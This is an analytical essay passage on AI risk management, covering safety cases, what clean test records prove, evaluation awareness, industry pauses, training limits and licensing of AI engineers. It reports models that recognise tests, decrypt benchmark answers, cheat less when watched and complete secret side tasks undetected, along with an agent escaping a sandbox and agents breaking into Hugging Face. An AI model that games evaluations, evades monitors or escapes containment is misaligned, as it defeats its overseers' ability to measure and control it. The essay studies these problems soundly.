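Developers have produced several documents of this kind since 2024, most of them narrower than the sketch. In an April review, *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management*, Ziosi, Plueckebaum and colleagues (2026) found that a few developers, including Anthropic and Google DeepMind, had begun to use safety cases for partial or specific risks. One example is the Sabotage Risk Report for Claude Opus 4.6, which Anthropic published on 10 February and linked from its *System Card* (2026) for that model. Broader Risk Reports followed in February and August. Anthropic's rewritten policy also asks for a "strong argument" at each threshold, where earlier versions listed required controls. But Anthropic still states its conclusions in words such as "low", which a reader cannot check against a limit as they could the number in the sketch.

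### What a clean test record proves

The arithmetic that gave 300 million years for Russell's limit on extinction risk also applies to tests of a model. If the model fails in a fraction p of its uses, the largest p that still leaves a 5% chance of n independent trials without a failure is the one for which

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05

Taking logarithms gives n × ln(1 − p) ≈ −3. When p is small, ln(1 − p) is very close to −p, so p ≈ 3/n. After n trials without a failure, a tester can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n.

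For a model that people use 100 million times a day, it works out like this:

| Clean trials | Highest failure rate they allow | Failures a day at that rate |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 100 | 3% | 3 million |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 30,000 |
| 1 million | 0.0003% | 300 |
| 3 billion | one in a billion | one every ten days |

The rates are upper limits, and the true rate may be far lower or even zero. But ten thousand trials without a failure are weaker evidence than they sound, because they leave room for up to 30,000 failures a day. How much that matters depends on the type of failure, since 30,000 deleted databases would close the company, while 30,000 clumsy answers would hardly bother anyone.

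American aviation rules require that failures which would prevent a safe landing occur no more than once in a billion flight-hours, as Ziosi and colleagues note. Engineers can calculate this figure from an aircraft's parts, so they don't have to fly it for three billion hours to check. A developer who can only test a model as a whole has to rely on trials. Billions of short trials may be possible, but people could not read all the results, so another program would have to judge them. If that program raised a false alarm once in a million answers, three billion trials would leave people with 3,000 false alarms to check by hand.

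Testers can do better by concentrating on the uses that could cause serious harm. If only one request in 10,000 concerns dangerous chemistry, a model with 100 million daily uses receives 10,000 such requests a day. If the model passes 10,000 trials on such requests without a failure, it could still fail up to about three times a day in use. This makes the defenders' case much stronger, as long as the testers know which uses are dangerous.

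All these figures depend on three conditions. The first is that real use resembles the test. Ordinary users may send roughly the requests that testers imagined, but an attacker looks for a wording that works and then repeats it. According to Ziosi and colleagues, a public competition collected more than 60,000 successful attacks on models from companies including Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta. Models also tend to be less safe in languages with little training text, and testers sometimes give models fewer attempts or worse tools than users later will.

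The trials also have to be independent. A tester who runs 100 prompts 100 times each has 10,000 results, but if the model handles each prompt in much the same way every time, those results provide little more information than 100 trials would, and the ceiling goes back up to about 3%.

Finally, the model has to behave in the test as it would anywhere else. Medicines do, but machines that run on software may not. In 2015 American regulators revealed that Volkswagen had programmed diesel cars to recognise emissions tests and pollute less during them than on the road. Language models can recognise tests without being programmed to.

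### Models that recognise tests

In November 2025, Anthropic's alignment assessment of Claude Opus 4.5 already covered "evaluation awareness", meaning whether the model notices that it is being tested. In March 2026 Anthropic found a model doing so on BrowseComp, a test of how well models find obscure information on the web. Anthropic's *Eval awareness in Claude Opus 4.6’s BrowseComp performance* (2026) describes runs in which the model worked out which test it was taking and decrypted the answers. By June, Anthropic was reporting that Claude Sonnet 5 said significantly more often than earlier models that it was being tested.

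A model may also recognise a test without mentioning it, so Anthropic has begun to examine what happens inside its models during tests. An investigator with interpretability tools goes through the record of each test, and a judge scores from 1 to 10 how far an internal sense of being tested shaped the model's behaviour. A score of 6 or more means that the awareness was linked to a concrete choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that 43% of the records for Mythos 5.2, released in November, reached that score. The figures for three earlier models were between 32% and 36%. As cheema points out, these percentages do not show whether the awareness made the models behave better or worse, or by how much.

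*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, 2026) reports an outside experiment on how often models cheated on a task designed to tempt them, with and without a line saying that the task was part of a benchmark of agent behaviour. Fable 5.2 cheated in 34% of runs without the line and in 7% with it, while Fable 5.1 barely changed, from 57% to 53%. The experiment was a couple of days' work on one artificial task, and peralice calls it very tentative. If the result holds up, a tester whose test is easy to recognise could underestimate the rate of cheating by a factor of about five.

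Tests can also make a model look less safe than it is in real use. *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness* (Hsu and Arnesen, OpenAI, 2026) compared how agents handle warnings, restrictions and obstacles in safety tests and in comparable real use. All six models studied did worse in the tests. Telling an agent that it was being tested made no significant difference, but telling it the test's purpose changed its results a lot, in opposite directions depending on whether the stated purpose was correct. The models that most often guessed the purpose wrongly had the largest gaps between tests and real use.

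The two results fit together better than they seem to, because peralice's line revealed both that there was a test and that it was about behaviour. In both studies, the model's belief about what was being tested seems to have mattered. The direction of the effect matters less for the 3/n calculation. If a model behaves differently in tests, its clean record shows how often it fails in tests, and applying that figure to real use requires another argument. Anthropic concedes part of this in its policy, declining to give guarantees about a technology that may "increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing".

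### From test results to risk

Even if a model behaved the same everywhere, a test result would not establish how risky it is. Other dangerous industries assess risk by how bad a harm would be and how likely it is. British nuclear regulators, for example, treat a risk of death above one in 10,000 per plant-year as unacceptable and a risk below one in a million as broadly acceptable. Frontier AI developers mostly use thresholds of ability instead. Ziosi and colleagues object that an ability is only part of a risk. A model's test score is the same whether ten people or a thousand want its help with a weapon, but the model is more dangerous if a thousand do.

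A threshold also needs a safety margin, because testers may miss something, users may find better ways to draw out the model's abilities, and safeguards may fail. The European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires one, but Ziosi and colleagues found that company frameworks often leave it out. Anthropic dropped its fixed margin in 2024, explaining in the policy's list of changes that the science of evaluation was not mature enough to set its size. That was an honest reason, but engineers who cannot calculate a margin normally choose a larger one.

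The link between test results and actual harm is also weak for other reasons. Real tasks have vague goals, agents interact with other agents, and some harm builds up over months of conversation that no short test covers. In the system card for Mythos 5.1, for example, Anthropic reported that a version of the model without the usual safety training scored in the range of concern on a test of running influence campaigns. The company called the finding inconclusive, partly because the targets were simulated people.

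Developers also increasingly measure a new model against a baseline, such as their own previous model or a competitor's. Anthropic's *Building strong safety evaluations* (2026) says that "safer than its predecessor" means the model "scored better on a set of evals someone built". Such comparisons can hide a slow increase in danger. If each of ten releases is 10% riskier than the one before, every increase looks small, but the last model is about 2.6 times as risky as the original. Ziosi and colleagues warn that moving baselines, together with competition between developers, may foster a "false sense of safety".

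Outside testers could catch some of these mistakes, but they often depend on the company they are testing. According to studies cited in the review, developers in many early audits chose and paid the auditor, decided what the audit would cover, and could sometimes block publication of bad results. Anthropic's rules for reviewers of its Risk Reports are better, because reviewers cannot have a financial interest in the company and may publish their disagreements. However, Anthropic still selects the reviewers, with the trust's approval.

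Ziosi and colleagues' second warning about false safety concerns safety cases. Engineers developed these for mature systems whose dangers they already knew fairly well. A safety case cannot rule out a danger that nobody thought of, and current methods are poor at identifying the dangers of frontier AI. A well-organised safety case with hundreds of pages of evidence may therefore reassure a board most about failures that are hard to predict and would do great damage, even though it contains the least evidence about them.

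### How defenders answer

Buhl and colleagues knew of this objection in 2024, since critics had raised it against safety cases in other industries for more than a decade. They admitted that there is little hard evidence that safety cases prevent accidents, although most people who work with them think they do. Their best answer is that developers will rely on some argument whenever they release a model, and outsiders can challenge it if it is written down. A reader of the sketch can ask who chose the dangerous abilities and whether the list is complete, but would have nothing to examine if an executive only expressed general confidence.

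Defenders can also say that the method has begun to correct itself. OpenAI's researchers found the gap between tests and real use by measuring it and are starting to track it. Anthropic raised its estimate of misalignment risk when its own incidents gave it reason to. Neither step required anyone to know how the models work. But the incidents had already happened by then, and a company can learn in this way only from failures it survives and notices.

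Another reply is that no single test has to be sufficient on its own. Suppose tests show that a model misbehaves in at most 0.03% of uses, and that a monitor misses at most one case in 100. Then at most three uses in a million go wrong unnoticed. At 100 million uses a day, that is 300 instead of 30,000. This multiplication is sound only if the monitor's misses are not concentrated in the cases where the model misbehaves, and only if someone can act on an alarm in time. A model that hides what it is doing breaks the first condition. Mythos 5.1 was among the most capable models Anthropic had tested at completing secret side tasks undetected, which the company took as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

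The reply works well for harms that are fairly common and fixable. If an agent sometimes books the wrong flight, tests will show roughly how often, customers will complain, and the developer can fix it. Requiring developers to understand the mechanism behind such systems would add cost but little safety. The reply works less well for a model that might behave well because it has recognised the test, since more trials of the same kind do not help.

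Developers can deal with a model's ability to recognise tests in two ways. They can make tests indistinguishable from real use, for example by replaying real tasks, and compare the results with what monitoring finds. Or they can look inside the model for signs that it recognises a test, as Anthropic did with Mythos 5.2. The second way departs from the view that nobody needs to know the mechanism, because it requires enough understanding to tell whether the model's good behaviour in a test is a response to the test, though not a full explanation of the model.

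## The view that careful developers should keep building

Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, holds that careful developers should keep building AI, because others will build it anyway and the world is safer with careful people among the leaders. Several competitors share this view in some form. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei recalls that he once faced the question of "whether to work in the field at all". Safety frameworks set out what a company should check before it releases a model, but they don't explain why people who think their product could end in catastrophe should be making it.

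### What the developers argue

Amodei argues that the chance of disaster from AI depends on how people build it, including how carefully they train a model, how well they can see inside it, and whether they will hold it back when something looks wrong. He also thinks a careful company makes its competitors safer, in what he calls a "Race to the Top", because they can copy the safety methods it publishes and have to compete with it for staff. He asks recruits who chose Anthropic because of a responsible practice to tell the companies they turned down. He says that once a few have done so, those companies nearly always take more interest in the practice.

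In an essay two months earlier, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), he described this as a middle way. He argued that not building would deprive people of the benefits or leave AI to authoritarian powers, and that building too fast would be reckless.

OpenAI's 2023 statement *Governance of superintelligence* gave two reasons for building AI far more capable than people. The company expected the technology to lead to a much better world, and it thought stopping would be very hard because the cost of building it falls every year and more groups can do so. In November 2026, OpenAI leaders Sam Altman and Greg Brockman wrote in *People must remain in control of the future* that competition also helps prevent a concentration of power.

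### Expected harm with and without the careful developer

The argument compares two worlds, so a reader can check it with a sum. Let b be the chance of catastrophe if a careless company leads when AI becomes dangerous, a the chance if the careful developer leads, and q the chance that it does lead. The careful developer's example may also improve the careless companies and lower their risk to b′. If someone is certain to build in any case, then

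risk without the careful developer = b

risk with the careful developer = q × a + (1 − q) × b′

Suppose, using invented numbers, that b is 20%, b′ is 18%, a is 10% and q is 40%. With the careful developer in the race, the risk is 0.4 × 10% + 0.6 × 18% = 14.8%, about a quarter lower than without it.

But one more strong company may also speed up the race. It attracts investment and pushes rivals to release sooner, which leaves everyone less time for safety work. Suppose the haste adds seven percentage points to the risk whoever leads:

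| Invented case | Risk if the careful developer leads | Risk if a careless one leads | Overall risk |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Careful developer stays out | – | 20% | 20% |
| It joins and the pace stays the same | 10% | 18% | 14.8% |
| It joins and speeds up the race | 17% | 25% | 21.8% |

With these numbers, joining does more harm than good if the haste it causes adds more than 5.2 percentage points to the risk. The result also depends on how likely others are to build anyway. If that chance were only 70%, the risk without the careful developer would be 0.7 × 20% = 14%, which is lower than the 14.8% risk with it, even if joining had no effect on the pace.

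In a comment under StanislavKrym's *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (2026), RogerDearnaley gave a shorter version of the argument: if things go well about 80% of the time when Anthropic moves quickly, and only 60% of the time when anyone else does, then Anthropic stopping alone is a bad bet. That is right if Anthropic's presence doesn't affect how fast the others move, but the two numbers don't account for the possibility that it does.

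Amodei concedes that the Race to the Top works better when a company is ahead, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic therefore draws others into a race to superintelligence as well as a race to be responsible. He thinks this is a poor trade because he finds even Anthropic's standards badly inadequate, and because Amodei admits that a company can set an example from second place.

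The industry's history gives this objection some support. In 2015 Altman wrote to Elon Musk that if AI was going to happen anyway, it would be "good for someone other than Google to do it first", and the two helped to found OpenAI. Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI and started Anthropic in 2021. Musk started xAI in 2023, after saying that he would have paused advanced AI if he could. People worried about the race started three of the companies in it. Nobody knows how fast Google would have moved alone. On the other side, Anthropic had a working version of Claude in 2022 but did not release it until March 2023, after OpenAI had released ChatGPT. Anthropic lost a head start by holding back and did not stop the race, which fits the premise about others.

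### Whether "someone else would do it" is an excuse

Bernard Williams gave a well-known hypothetical example of this premise in *A Critique of Utilitarianism* (1973). George, a chemist with a family and no job, is offered a post researching chemical and biological weapons, which he opposes. If he refuses, the post will go to a man who will pursue the work with more zeal. If only outcomes matter, George should accept. Williams thought this reasoning was incomplete, because each of us is specially responsible for what we do ourselves, and George would have to act against convictions central to his life.

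George's case supports careful developers less than it seems to. George would do good by working slowly, whereas a company that wants to lead has to work at least as fast as its rivals. The company is more like a George who becomes the laboratory's best chemist to gain a say in its safety rules. That may still be the right choice, but his influence would have to do more good than his additional weapons research does harm.

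Derek Parfit raised a different difficulty in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). Two people shoot a man at the same moment, and either shot would have killed him. Each can truthfully say that he would have died anyway, yet together they killed him, and Parfit concluded that each acted wrongly. Leading AI companies are in a similar position if each continues because the rest would. Development may well continue if any one of them stops, but it would not if they all did. So this excuse can at most justify a company in continuing while the others do, not in turning down a workable agreement for all of them to stop.

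Opponents of abolishing the British slave trade used the same excuse, arguing that other nations would take the trade over. William Pitt, the prime minister, replied in 1792 that other nations could say the same about Britain, and that the trade would never end if every nation waited for the others. Slave trading was wrong in itself, which few people would say of building AI, so the comparison only concerns the form of the excuse. Britain stopped in 1807 and then spent decades using treaties and its navy to press other countries to follow, but an AI company that stopped could not use force to make its competitors do the same.

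As a factual claim, the premise is fairly sound for a single company. Amodei writes that the leading American developers are rarely more than a few months apart, so if one withdrew, the others would soon reach the same point. The premise is weaker for all of them together. He puts Chinese models 6 to 12 months behind, so a joint American stop might gain roughly that much time before anyone else caught up.

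### Slowing down in November 2026

A developer who justifies building by promising to slow down when it matters must at some point slow down. In September, Amodei called for a slower pace. On 30 November he announced that Anthropic had delayed pretraining its next model by at least six weeks, from November to January. Pretraining is the first stage of training, in which a model learns to predict text. He said the company wanted to improve alignment and the security of the model's weights, and that no incident had prompted the delay. According to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI* (2026), Anthropic moved staff to security and monitoring and fixed more than 18,000 security issues in its internal systems.

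Anthropic will also wait 14 days before it uses a new frontier model to help build the next one. The wait is meant to slow recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems faster than people can follow. Amodei recommends that the whole industry wait 60 to 90 days, so his own company's wait is less than a quarter of the shortest he recommends. He calls the 14-day wait an experiment and may lengthen it.

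The AI Futures Project, a nonprofit forecasting group, has estimated how much time these measures would gain. In *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (Lifland, 2026), it put the effect of the six-week delay at a median of 2 to 3 days before dangerous capabilities arrive, and added that this was probably slightly too low. The waiting periods do better:

| Waiting period, if kept up throughout | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
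| --- | --- | --- |
| 14 days | about 2 weeks | about 4 weeks |
| 60–90 days | about 2 months | about 3.5–5 months |

These are medians with wide uncertainty. The second row generously assumes that the rule takes effect in January 2027 and covers every small improvement to a model.

A six-week delay to one model can set AI progress back by only a few days because research continues in the meantime. Anthropic's staff can keep testing new methods on a smaller scale, and the delayed model will benefit from what they find. But a wait applied to every new model slows the research too. The estimate is a good reason to doubt that the six-week delay would slow AI much. It has little bearing on the delay's stated purpose, since 18,000 security fixes are worth having even if dangerous capabilities arrive no later.

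Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether the pause might be "safety-washing", with the company moving to the next stage of training as it would have done anyway. An outsider can't tell from the announcement, although a third reader thought that a fake pause would provoke a whistleblower. Investors do not seem to have expected the pause to do the company much harm. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic hits pause on the release of its next AI model*, reported that the shares jumped on the news and were up about 8% in early trading. One morning's share price is weak evidence, but it does not suggest that caution ruins a company.

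*OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI halted work on its strongest models in September, when an AI agent got out of a sandbox, a closed environment for training. OpenAI said that this came "at a real competitive cost". On 30 November, Altman and Brockman proposed that all the leading companies agree on limits to how far AI may exceed human ability. A company would have to show adequate safeguards before passing each limit, and the limits could loosen as safety methods improved. Altman and Brockman did not say where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, or what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

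### A speed limit and its yardstick

Altman and Brockman suggested measuring progress by perplexity, which OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, had proposed a week earlier. A language model predicts tokens, which are words or fragments of words, and its perplexity is e raised to the power of its average loss per token. A loss of 0.7 gives a perplexity of about 2, which means the model's predictions are on average as uncertain as a choice between two equally likely tokens.

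Davidmanheim (2026), in *OpenAI proposes "common limits" for training, but...*, quotes Pachocki's forecast of "further transformative capabilities" at a loss of about 0.68 to 0.7. Pachocki wants developers to agree on a limit and stay within it until their ability to understand and monitor AI reaches a definite milestone. His proposal resembles Wiener's 1960 demand that understanding keep pace with performance, but it includes a number.

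Loss per token is hard to compare between companies. Davidmanheim points out that Anthropic's models divide text into more tokens per word than OpenAI's, which lowers their loss per token. Suppose two equally good models each have a total loss of 140 on the same passage. If one splits it into 140 tokens and the other into 200, their losses per token are 1.0 and 0.7. Measuring loss per letter would remove this difference.

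Anthropic's chief science officer, Jared Kaplan, replied on 4 December in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). He welcomed the idea of shared measures and published Anthropic's own loss figures, but he thought that loss has three drawbacks as the basis for a limit. 凤凰网's *Anthropic回应AI限速设想* (2026), a Chinese news report, gives the details:

- **It misses later training.** After pretraining, developers use reinforcement learning, which rewards a model for good answers and solved problems. OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1 have almost the same loss, but Anthropic's internal measure of overall ability gives them 127 and 142.5. GPT-4.5 has a lower loss than o3 and a lower score, 137 against 149, so a limit on loss would have stopped the weaker model first.
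- **It is easy to game.** A company could change its training so that the loss looks worse while the model stays as capable.
- **It could push companies towards reinforcement learning.** Kaplan thinks this stage carries more risk of misalignment. Anthropic has thousands of training environments for it, and has evidence that faulty ones contributed to recent incidents.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give an example of how a company could game such a limit. It could train a very capable model that never uses the letter Z. The model would give Z a probability of zero, and since −ln(0) is infinite, its perplexity would be infinite on any text containing a Z. An auditor would notice that trick but might miss a subtler one. They also worry that companies would keep discovering better methods while the limit was in place,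 and could quickly make up the lost time once someone lifted or broke it.

Even so, they favour the proposal, preferably with limits on research as well, because a flawed standard can improve and the extra time may be worthwhile. Kaplan would also track how capable models are after all their training, how well they can evade monitoring, and how much AI speeds up AI research. His figures for GPT-4.5 and o3 are strong evidence against relying on loss alone. But his additions depend partly on tests of finished models, which a model may recognise as tests, whereas it is hard to see how a raw pretrained model could fake its ability to predict text.

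### The recombinant-DNA moratorium

Biologists once agreed to pause some of their own work. In the early 1970s they learned to join DNA from different organisms and multiply it in bacteria. Paul Berg of Stanford University planned to put DNA from a virus that causes tumours in animals into a bacterium that lives in the human gut, but he postponed the experiment when colleagues objected. In July 1974 Berg and ten others published a letter asking scientists everywhere to defer experiments that would either give bacteria new genes for toxins or antibiotic resistance, or join DNA from animal viruses to DNA that could copy itself in bacteria. Other research continued. Berg later said that scientists observed the pause.

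The 1974 moratorium on some recombinant DNA experiments lasted about seven months. In February 1975 some 140 people, most of them scientists, met at the Asilomar conference centre in California and replaced it with rules that required stricter containment for riskier experiments. Containment meant both sealed laboratories and weakened bacteria that could not survive outside them. A few experiments stayed off limits. In June 1976 the National Institutes of Health (NIH), which funded much of American biology, made similar rules a condition of its grants. It relaxed them over the following years as the feared harms failed to appear.

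The AI companies lack most of what made the biologists' pause work. Berg's letter named particular experiments, so biologists knew whether they were doing one, but Pachocki and Kaplan have yet to agree on what to measure. AI has no counterpart to the weakened bacterium, and OpenAI's agent escaped even from its sandbox. Investors and customers pay for frontier AI, so no single funder can impose rules by threatening to withdraw its money. The biologists also stopped before there was much money to be made. Once there was, some became less patient. In 1977 a group at the University of California, San Francisco, racing others to clone the insulin gene, used a DNA carrier the NIH had not yet certified.

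Asilomar also raised the question of whether researchers should police themselves, which AI companies now face. Critics complained that scientists had settled a matter of public safety among themselves, and in 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, imposed its own temporary ban on some of the research at Harvard and MIT. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, asks whether the AI industry should be allowed to police itself, and points out that Amodei called for a slowdown when his company was ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares. Amodei replies that he wants legislation that would bind Anthropic too. Such legislation would answer the charge of self-policing if it passed, but until then Anthropic decides how long its own pauses last.

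### Critics who want a halt

Some critics want a much longer slowdown than a few weeks. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the AI Futures Project proposed in July that the world delay superintelligence until 2040. Lifland argues that making the risk very small would take many years of slower development. America's lead over China is much shorter than that, so the slowdown would probably need an international agreement. He wants companies to pause AI research as soon as possible, partly to show China that the United States is serious.

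Amodei answers that a halt is neither feasible nor desirable, because authoritarian states might build the technology first, its benefits are great, and he believes companies can build it safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if he lost that belief. He does not say what evidence would change his mind, so nobody can hold him to the promise.

Lifland and Amodei disagree less than they seem to. If negotiations failed and China raced ahead, Lifland would want development to resume as slowly as possible without losing to China, which is close to what Amodei recommends now. They disagree about whether to stop before the talks or keep building during them. There is no good evidence on whether a pause would persuade China or give away an advantage that American negotiators could have traded.

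The critics have a stronger case when they question what the comparison of expected harm proves. It may show that a careful developer lowers the risk, but not that the remaining risk is acceptable. RogerDearnaley puts Amodei's own estimates of the chance of doom at around 15 to 25%. People who never agreed to a 15% risk have reason to object, even if the risk would have been 20% without the company. Defenders can reply that no single company could eliminate the risk by leaving. That excuses a developer for the risk it cannot remove only if it does what it can to get everyone to slow down.

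### Critics who reject "responsible" AI

The linguist Emily Bender and the journalist Decca Muldowney reject the middle ground of "responsible" AI for different reasons. Bender doubts that superintelligence is coming. In *The AI Con* (2025), written with the sociologist Alex Hanna, she treats "AI" as a marketing term and warnings of doom as another kind of hype, because they make the products sound powerful. She is concerned with harms people already suffer. Companies take writing and art without permission, pay workers poorly to label disturbing material, and sell employers a cheap substitute for staff. Critics of this kind think that a company that does these things carefully still does harm, and that calling it responsible helps it sell more.

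Critics of this view can point to the record of Anthropic, the best-known careful developer. In 2025 it agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle a lawsuit by authors whose books it had downloaded from pirate libraries.

Defenders can reply that developers could fix much of this by paying for data and treating workers better, and that a careful company could be the first to do so. They also have a good answer to the charge of hype. According to The Straits Times, METR found in November that Anthropic's models were improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI, and a product that speeds up its maker's work this much is more than marketing. But the harms Bender describes do not depend on whether the technology works. The argument from replaceability is weakest here, because the authors whose books were copied would have had the same complaint even if another company had been ready to copy them.

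## The view that the duty must be enforced by licences and law

A company that sets its own limits can also loosen them. Some lawyers, philosophers and officials therefore think AI researchers will reliably meet a duty to understand and control their systems only if outsiders can punish them for neglecting it. Some would license engineers as states license doctors, while others would rely on lawsuits or on statutes that bind the companies.

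### Bridgman's division of labour

Percy Bridgman, a Harvard physicist who won the Nobel Prize in 1946, held researchers responsible for much less. In *Scientists and Social Responsibility* (1947), he rejected the idea, common after Hiroshima, that scientists must ensure that people use their discoveries well. He argued that nobody expects a miner to make sure his iron never ends up in weapons aimed at his own country. A discovery may have thousands of uses, he added, and a scientist who tried to police them all would have no time left for science. Bridgman thought that society should decide on uses through its own institutions, and that it had no right to impose the job on a few people because they happened to be good at physics.

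In 1939 he had announced in the journal *Science* that he would no longer show his apparatus to citizens of totalitarian states or discuss his experiments with them. But a scientist can make that choice for himself without believing that society may demand it of every physicist.

Bridgman's argument suits AI developers less well than it suits someone who publishes a fact about nature, because developers do much more than the miner. They train the model, choose its safeguards, run it on their own computers and sell access to it every day. His division of labour also assumes that society knows enough to decide, but much of the knowledge about a frontier model stays inside the company that built it. Even so, his view is not an argument against regulation, because society needs laws if it is to decide how people use a technology.

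### Whom experts hold responsible

AI experts today tend to give the job to both sides. For *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), Saeri, Graham and colleagues asked 272 experts from 37 countries about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-assisted weapons. They used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, see the others' answers and reasons, and can then revise their own. The three rounds ran monthly from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them. Experts rated only the risks they knew about, so each risk had between 34 and 163 raters.

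For each risk, the experts scored seven groups from 1 (not at all responsible) to 5 (primarily responsible). Developers of general-purpose AI received median scores of 4 to 5 on nearly all the risks. Governments, regulators and standards bodies, scored as one group, also received 4 to 5 on most. Members of the public affected by AI received 2 to 3 on most, although the experts thought them among the most exposed to harm. Saeri and colleagues defined consensus as more than 60% of experts choosing the median and at least 90% scoring within one point of it. The developers' scores met that test for most risks.

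The experts were worried too, and saw at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm by 2030 from 18 of the 24 risks if companies and governments carried on as they were. "Catastrophic" could mean more than a million deaths or, at a much lower threshold, more than $100 billion in losses.

The scores need careful interpretation. Responsibility in this study combined an obligation to act, the ability to act and a causal role in the harm, so a developer could score 5 mainly because it was able to help. The groups did not separate a company from the engineers it employs. Some of the experts had put themselves forward, and 79% came from Europe or North America. The experts were not asked which measures would work, so the study is not evidence for licences in particular.

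Saeri and colleagues argue against leaving safety to developers, because a company that slows down to make its model safer pays the whole cost while most of the benefit goes to other people. They conclude that regulation, liability or compulsory insurance would have to shift some of the cost of harm back to the developer. They also warn that the two groups with the highest scores could fail together, because companies under competitive pressure have reason to lobby for weaker rules.

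### Norms and oaths

Professions can punish their members without help from the state. Rob Reich, a political philosopher at Stanford University, compared AI with gene editing in an interview published as Stanford HAI's *Rob Reich* (2022). After Jennifer Doudna and others developed CRISPR, a tool for editing genes, biologists agreed not to use it on human eggs, sperm or embryos. When one researcher did so anyway, colleagues shunned him, conferences withdrew their invitations and journals would not publish his work. Reich could think of almost no AI scientist who had lost their standing over a model they had built. He called the field "a late-stage teenager", aware of its powers but without the judgement to match.

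The comparison is good, but it also shows the weakness of norms. The biologists' agreement did not prevent the experiment, and it was a Chinese court that sent the researcher to prison. Besides norms, Reich wants outside auditors and review boards like those that approve medical research on people. He also doubts that one company's code of conduct makes society better off if bad practice continues at another.

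An oath would demand less than licensing. Dana Suskind, a surgeon at the University of Chicago, drafted one for AI engineers in *AI Engineers Need Their Own Hippocratic Oath. Here’s What It Should Say* (2025) and named it after the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton. It includes the promise "I will not create tools that cannot be overseen, controlled, or reversed." Taken literally, that would rule out publishing a model's weights, since nobody can recall the copies. Engineers who wanted to publish weights would read the promise less literally, and no one would have the authority to tell them they were wrong. In medicine, a board has that authority over doctors who harm patients, regardless of any oath they took.

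### A licence to build commercial AI

The most detailed plan centres on a board of that kind. In *AI's Hippocratic Oath*, Chinmayi Sharma (2025), a law professor at Fordham University, proposes treating AI engineering as a profession like medicine. She starts from the COVID-19 pandemic, when engineers built hundreds of AI tools to diagnose patients and predict how they would fare, some within four weeks. One review examined 62 such models and found none fit for clinical use, but hospitals were already using tools like them. Sharma blames engineers who either did not know how to build better systems or had orders not to.

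Anyone who builds commercial AI products would need a licence. Academic researchers and open-source contributors would not, just as a scientist who studies a new drug in a laboratory is not practising medicine. A federal board would decide difficult cases, such as whether someone who only collects training data or only tests models counts as an AI engineer, and could create different grades of licence.

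To get a licence, an engineer would have to take an accredited degree and show competence before entering the field. Sharma notes that few AI degrees require courses in safety, security or ethics, and she would make them compulsory. The profession would then write detailed standards for each area of use. Her model is the American Psychiatric Association's manual of mental disorders, which thousands of experts drafted, tested and opened to public comment over six years. She calls existing documents such as the ACM code "threadbare" by comparison.

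Engineers who fell short could face a fine, probation, suspension or the loss of their licence. Anyone they harmed, customer or not, could sue them for malpractice, and no contract could waive that right. When many people build a system, Sharma would hold the engineer who gave final approval responsible for all of it. She bases this on the 1981 collapse of two walkways at the Hyatt Regency hotel in Kansas City, which killed 114 people. The engineers' professional society rejected the defence that each engineer was responsible only for their own part.

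The licence is also meant to protect engineers from their employers. Suppose a manager orders an engineer to skip a safety test so that a product can launch on Friday. Today, the engineer might lose their job for refusing. If the profession's standards required the test, an engineer who skipped it could lose their licence, and the company could face a lawsuit. *Setting a Higher Bar* (Sharma, 2023), an earlier and shorter version of the plan, compares this with a hospital, which cannot cut its budget so far that its doctors would have to commit malpractice.

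This is the best feature of the plan, because it weakens the excuse that someone else would do the work. The manager could not easily replace the engineer, since every other licensed engineer would run the same risk and an unlicensed one could not lawfully do the job. But an engineer who objects to something the standards don't cover has no more power than before.

The exemption for research is harder to defend. The AI agents that broke into the company Hugging Face in July 2026 were running on experimental OpenAI models in a research environment, and customers were not using them. A board could read "commercial" broadly enough to include the people who ran those tests. Otherwise, the plan would exempt some of the most dangerous work in the field.

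### Could licensing work?

After reading a draft, the security expert Bruce Schneier could see the appeal of licensing, but he wrote in *Licensing AI Engineers* (2024) that "it never seemed feasible" and might not be now. He gave no reasons in the post, but some can be found in the history of software licences.

Texas began to license software engineers in 1998. A national exam followed in 2013, but the council that ran it dropped it after 2019 because only 81 people had taken it in five sittings. Few programmers had reason to sit the exam, since most American states do not require a licence for engineers who work for a company, and employers did not ask for one. Sharma's licence would be compulsory, so it could not fail for lack of candidates. But Congress would first have to impose licensing on a powerful industry whose employers and workers had shown almost no interest in it.

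The lack of agreed standards is a bigger obstacle. The chief scientists of OpenAI and Anthropic do not yet agree on how to measure what a model can do. Anthropic replaced its September models in November, so a manual that took six years to write would be out of date long before it appeared. Sharma answers that no profession has complete standards and that minimum standards are still worth having. This is true, and a board could already write some useful rules, such as keeping records of safety decisions and keeping monitoring on during dangerous tests. But it could not write a rule for showing that a frontier model is safe, because nobody knows how to show that.

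Sharma prefers a federal licence to fifty state ones because AI crosses state lines easily, but it crosses national borders just as easily. The United States could refuse to let companies sell models built by unlicensed engineers, much as it can turn away medicines from foreign factories that fail inspection. However, it would have trouble stopping anyone from downloading a model's weights, and a company could move its research abroad.

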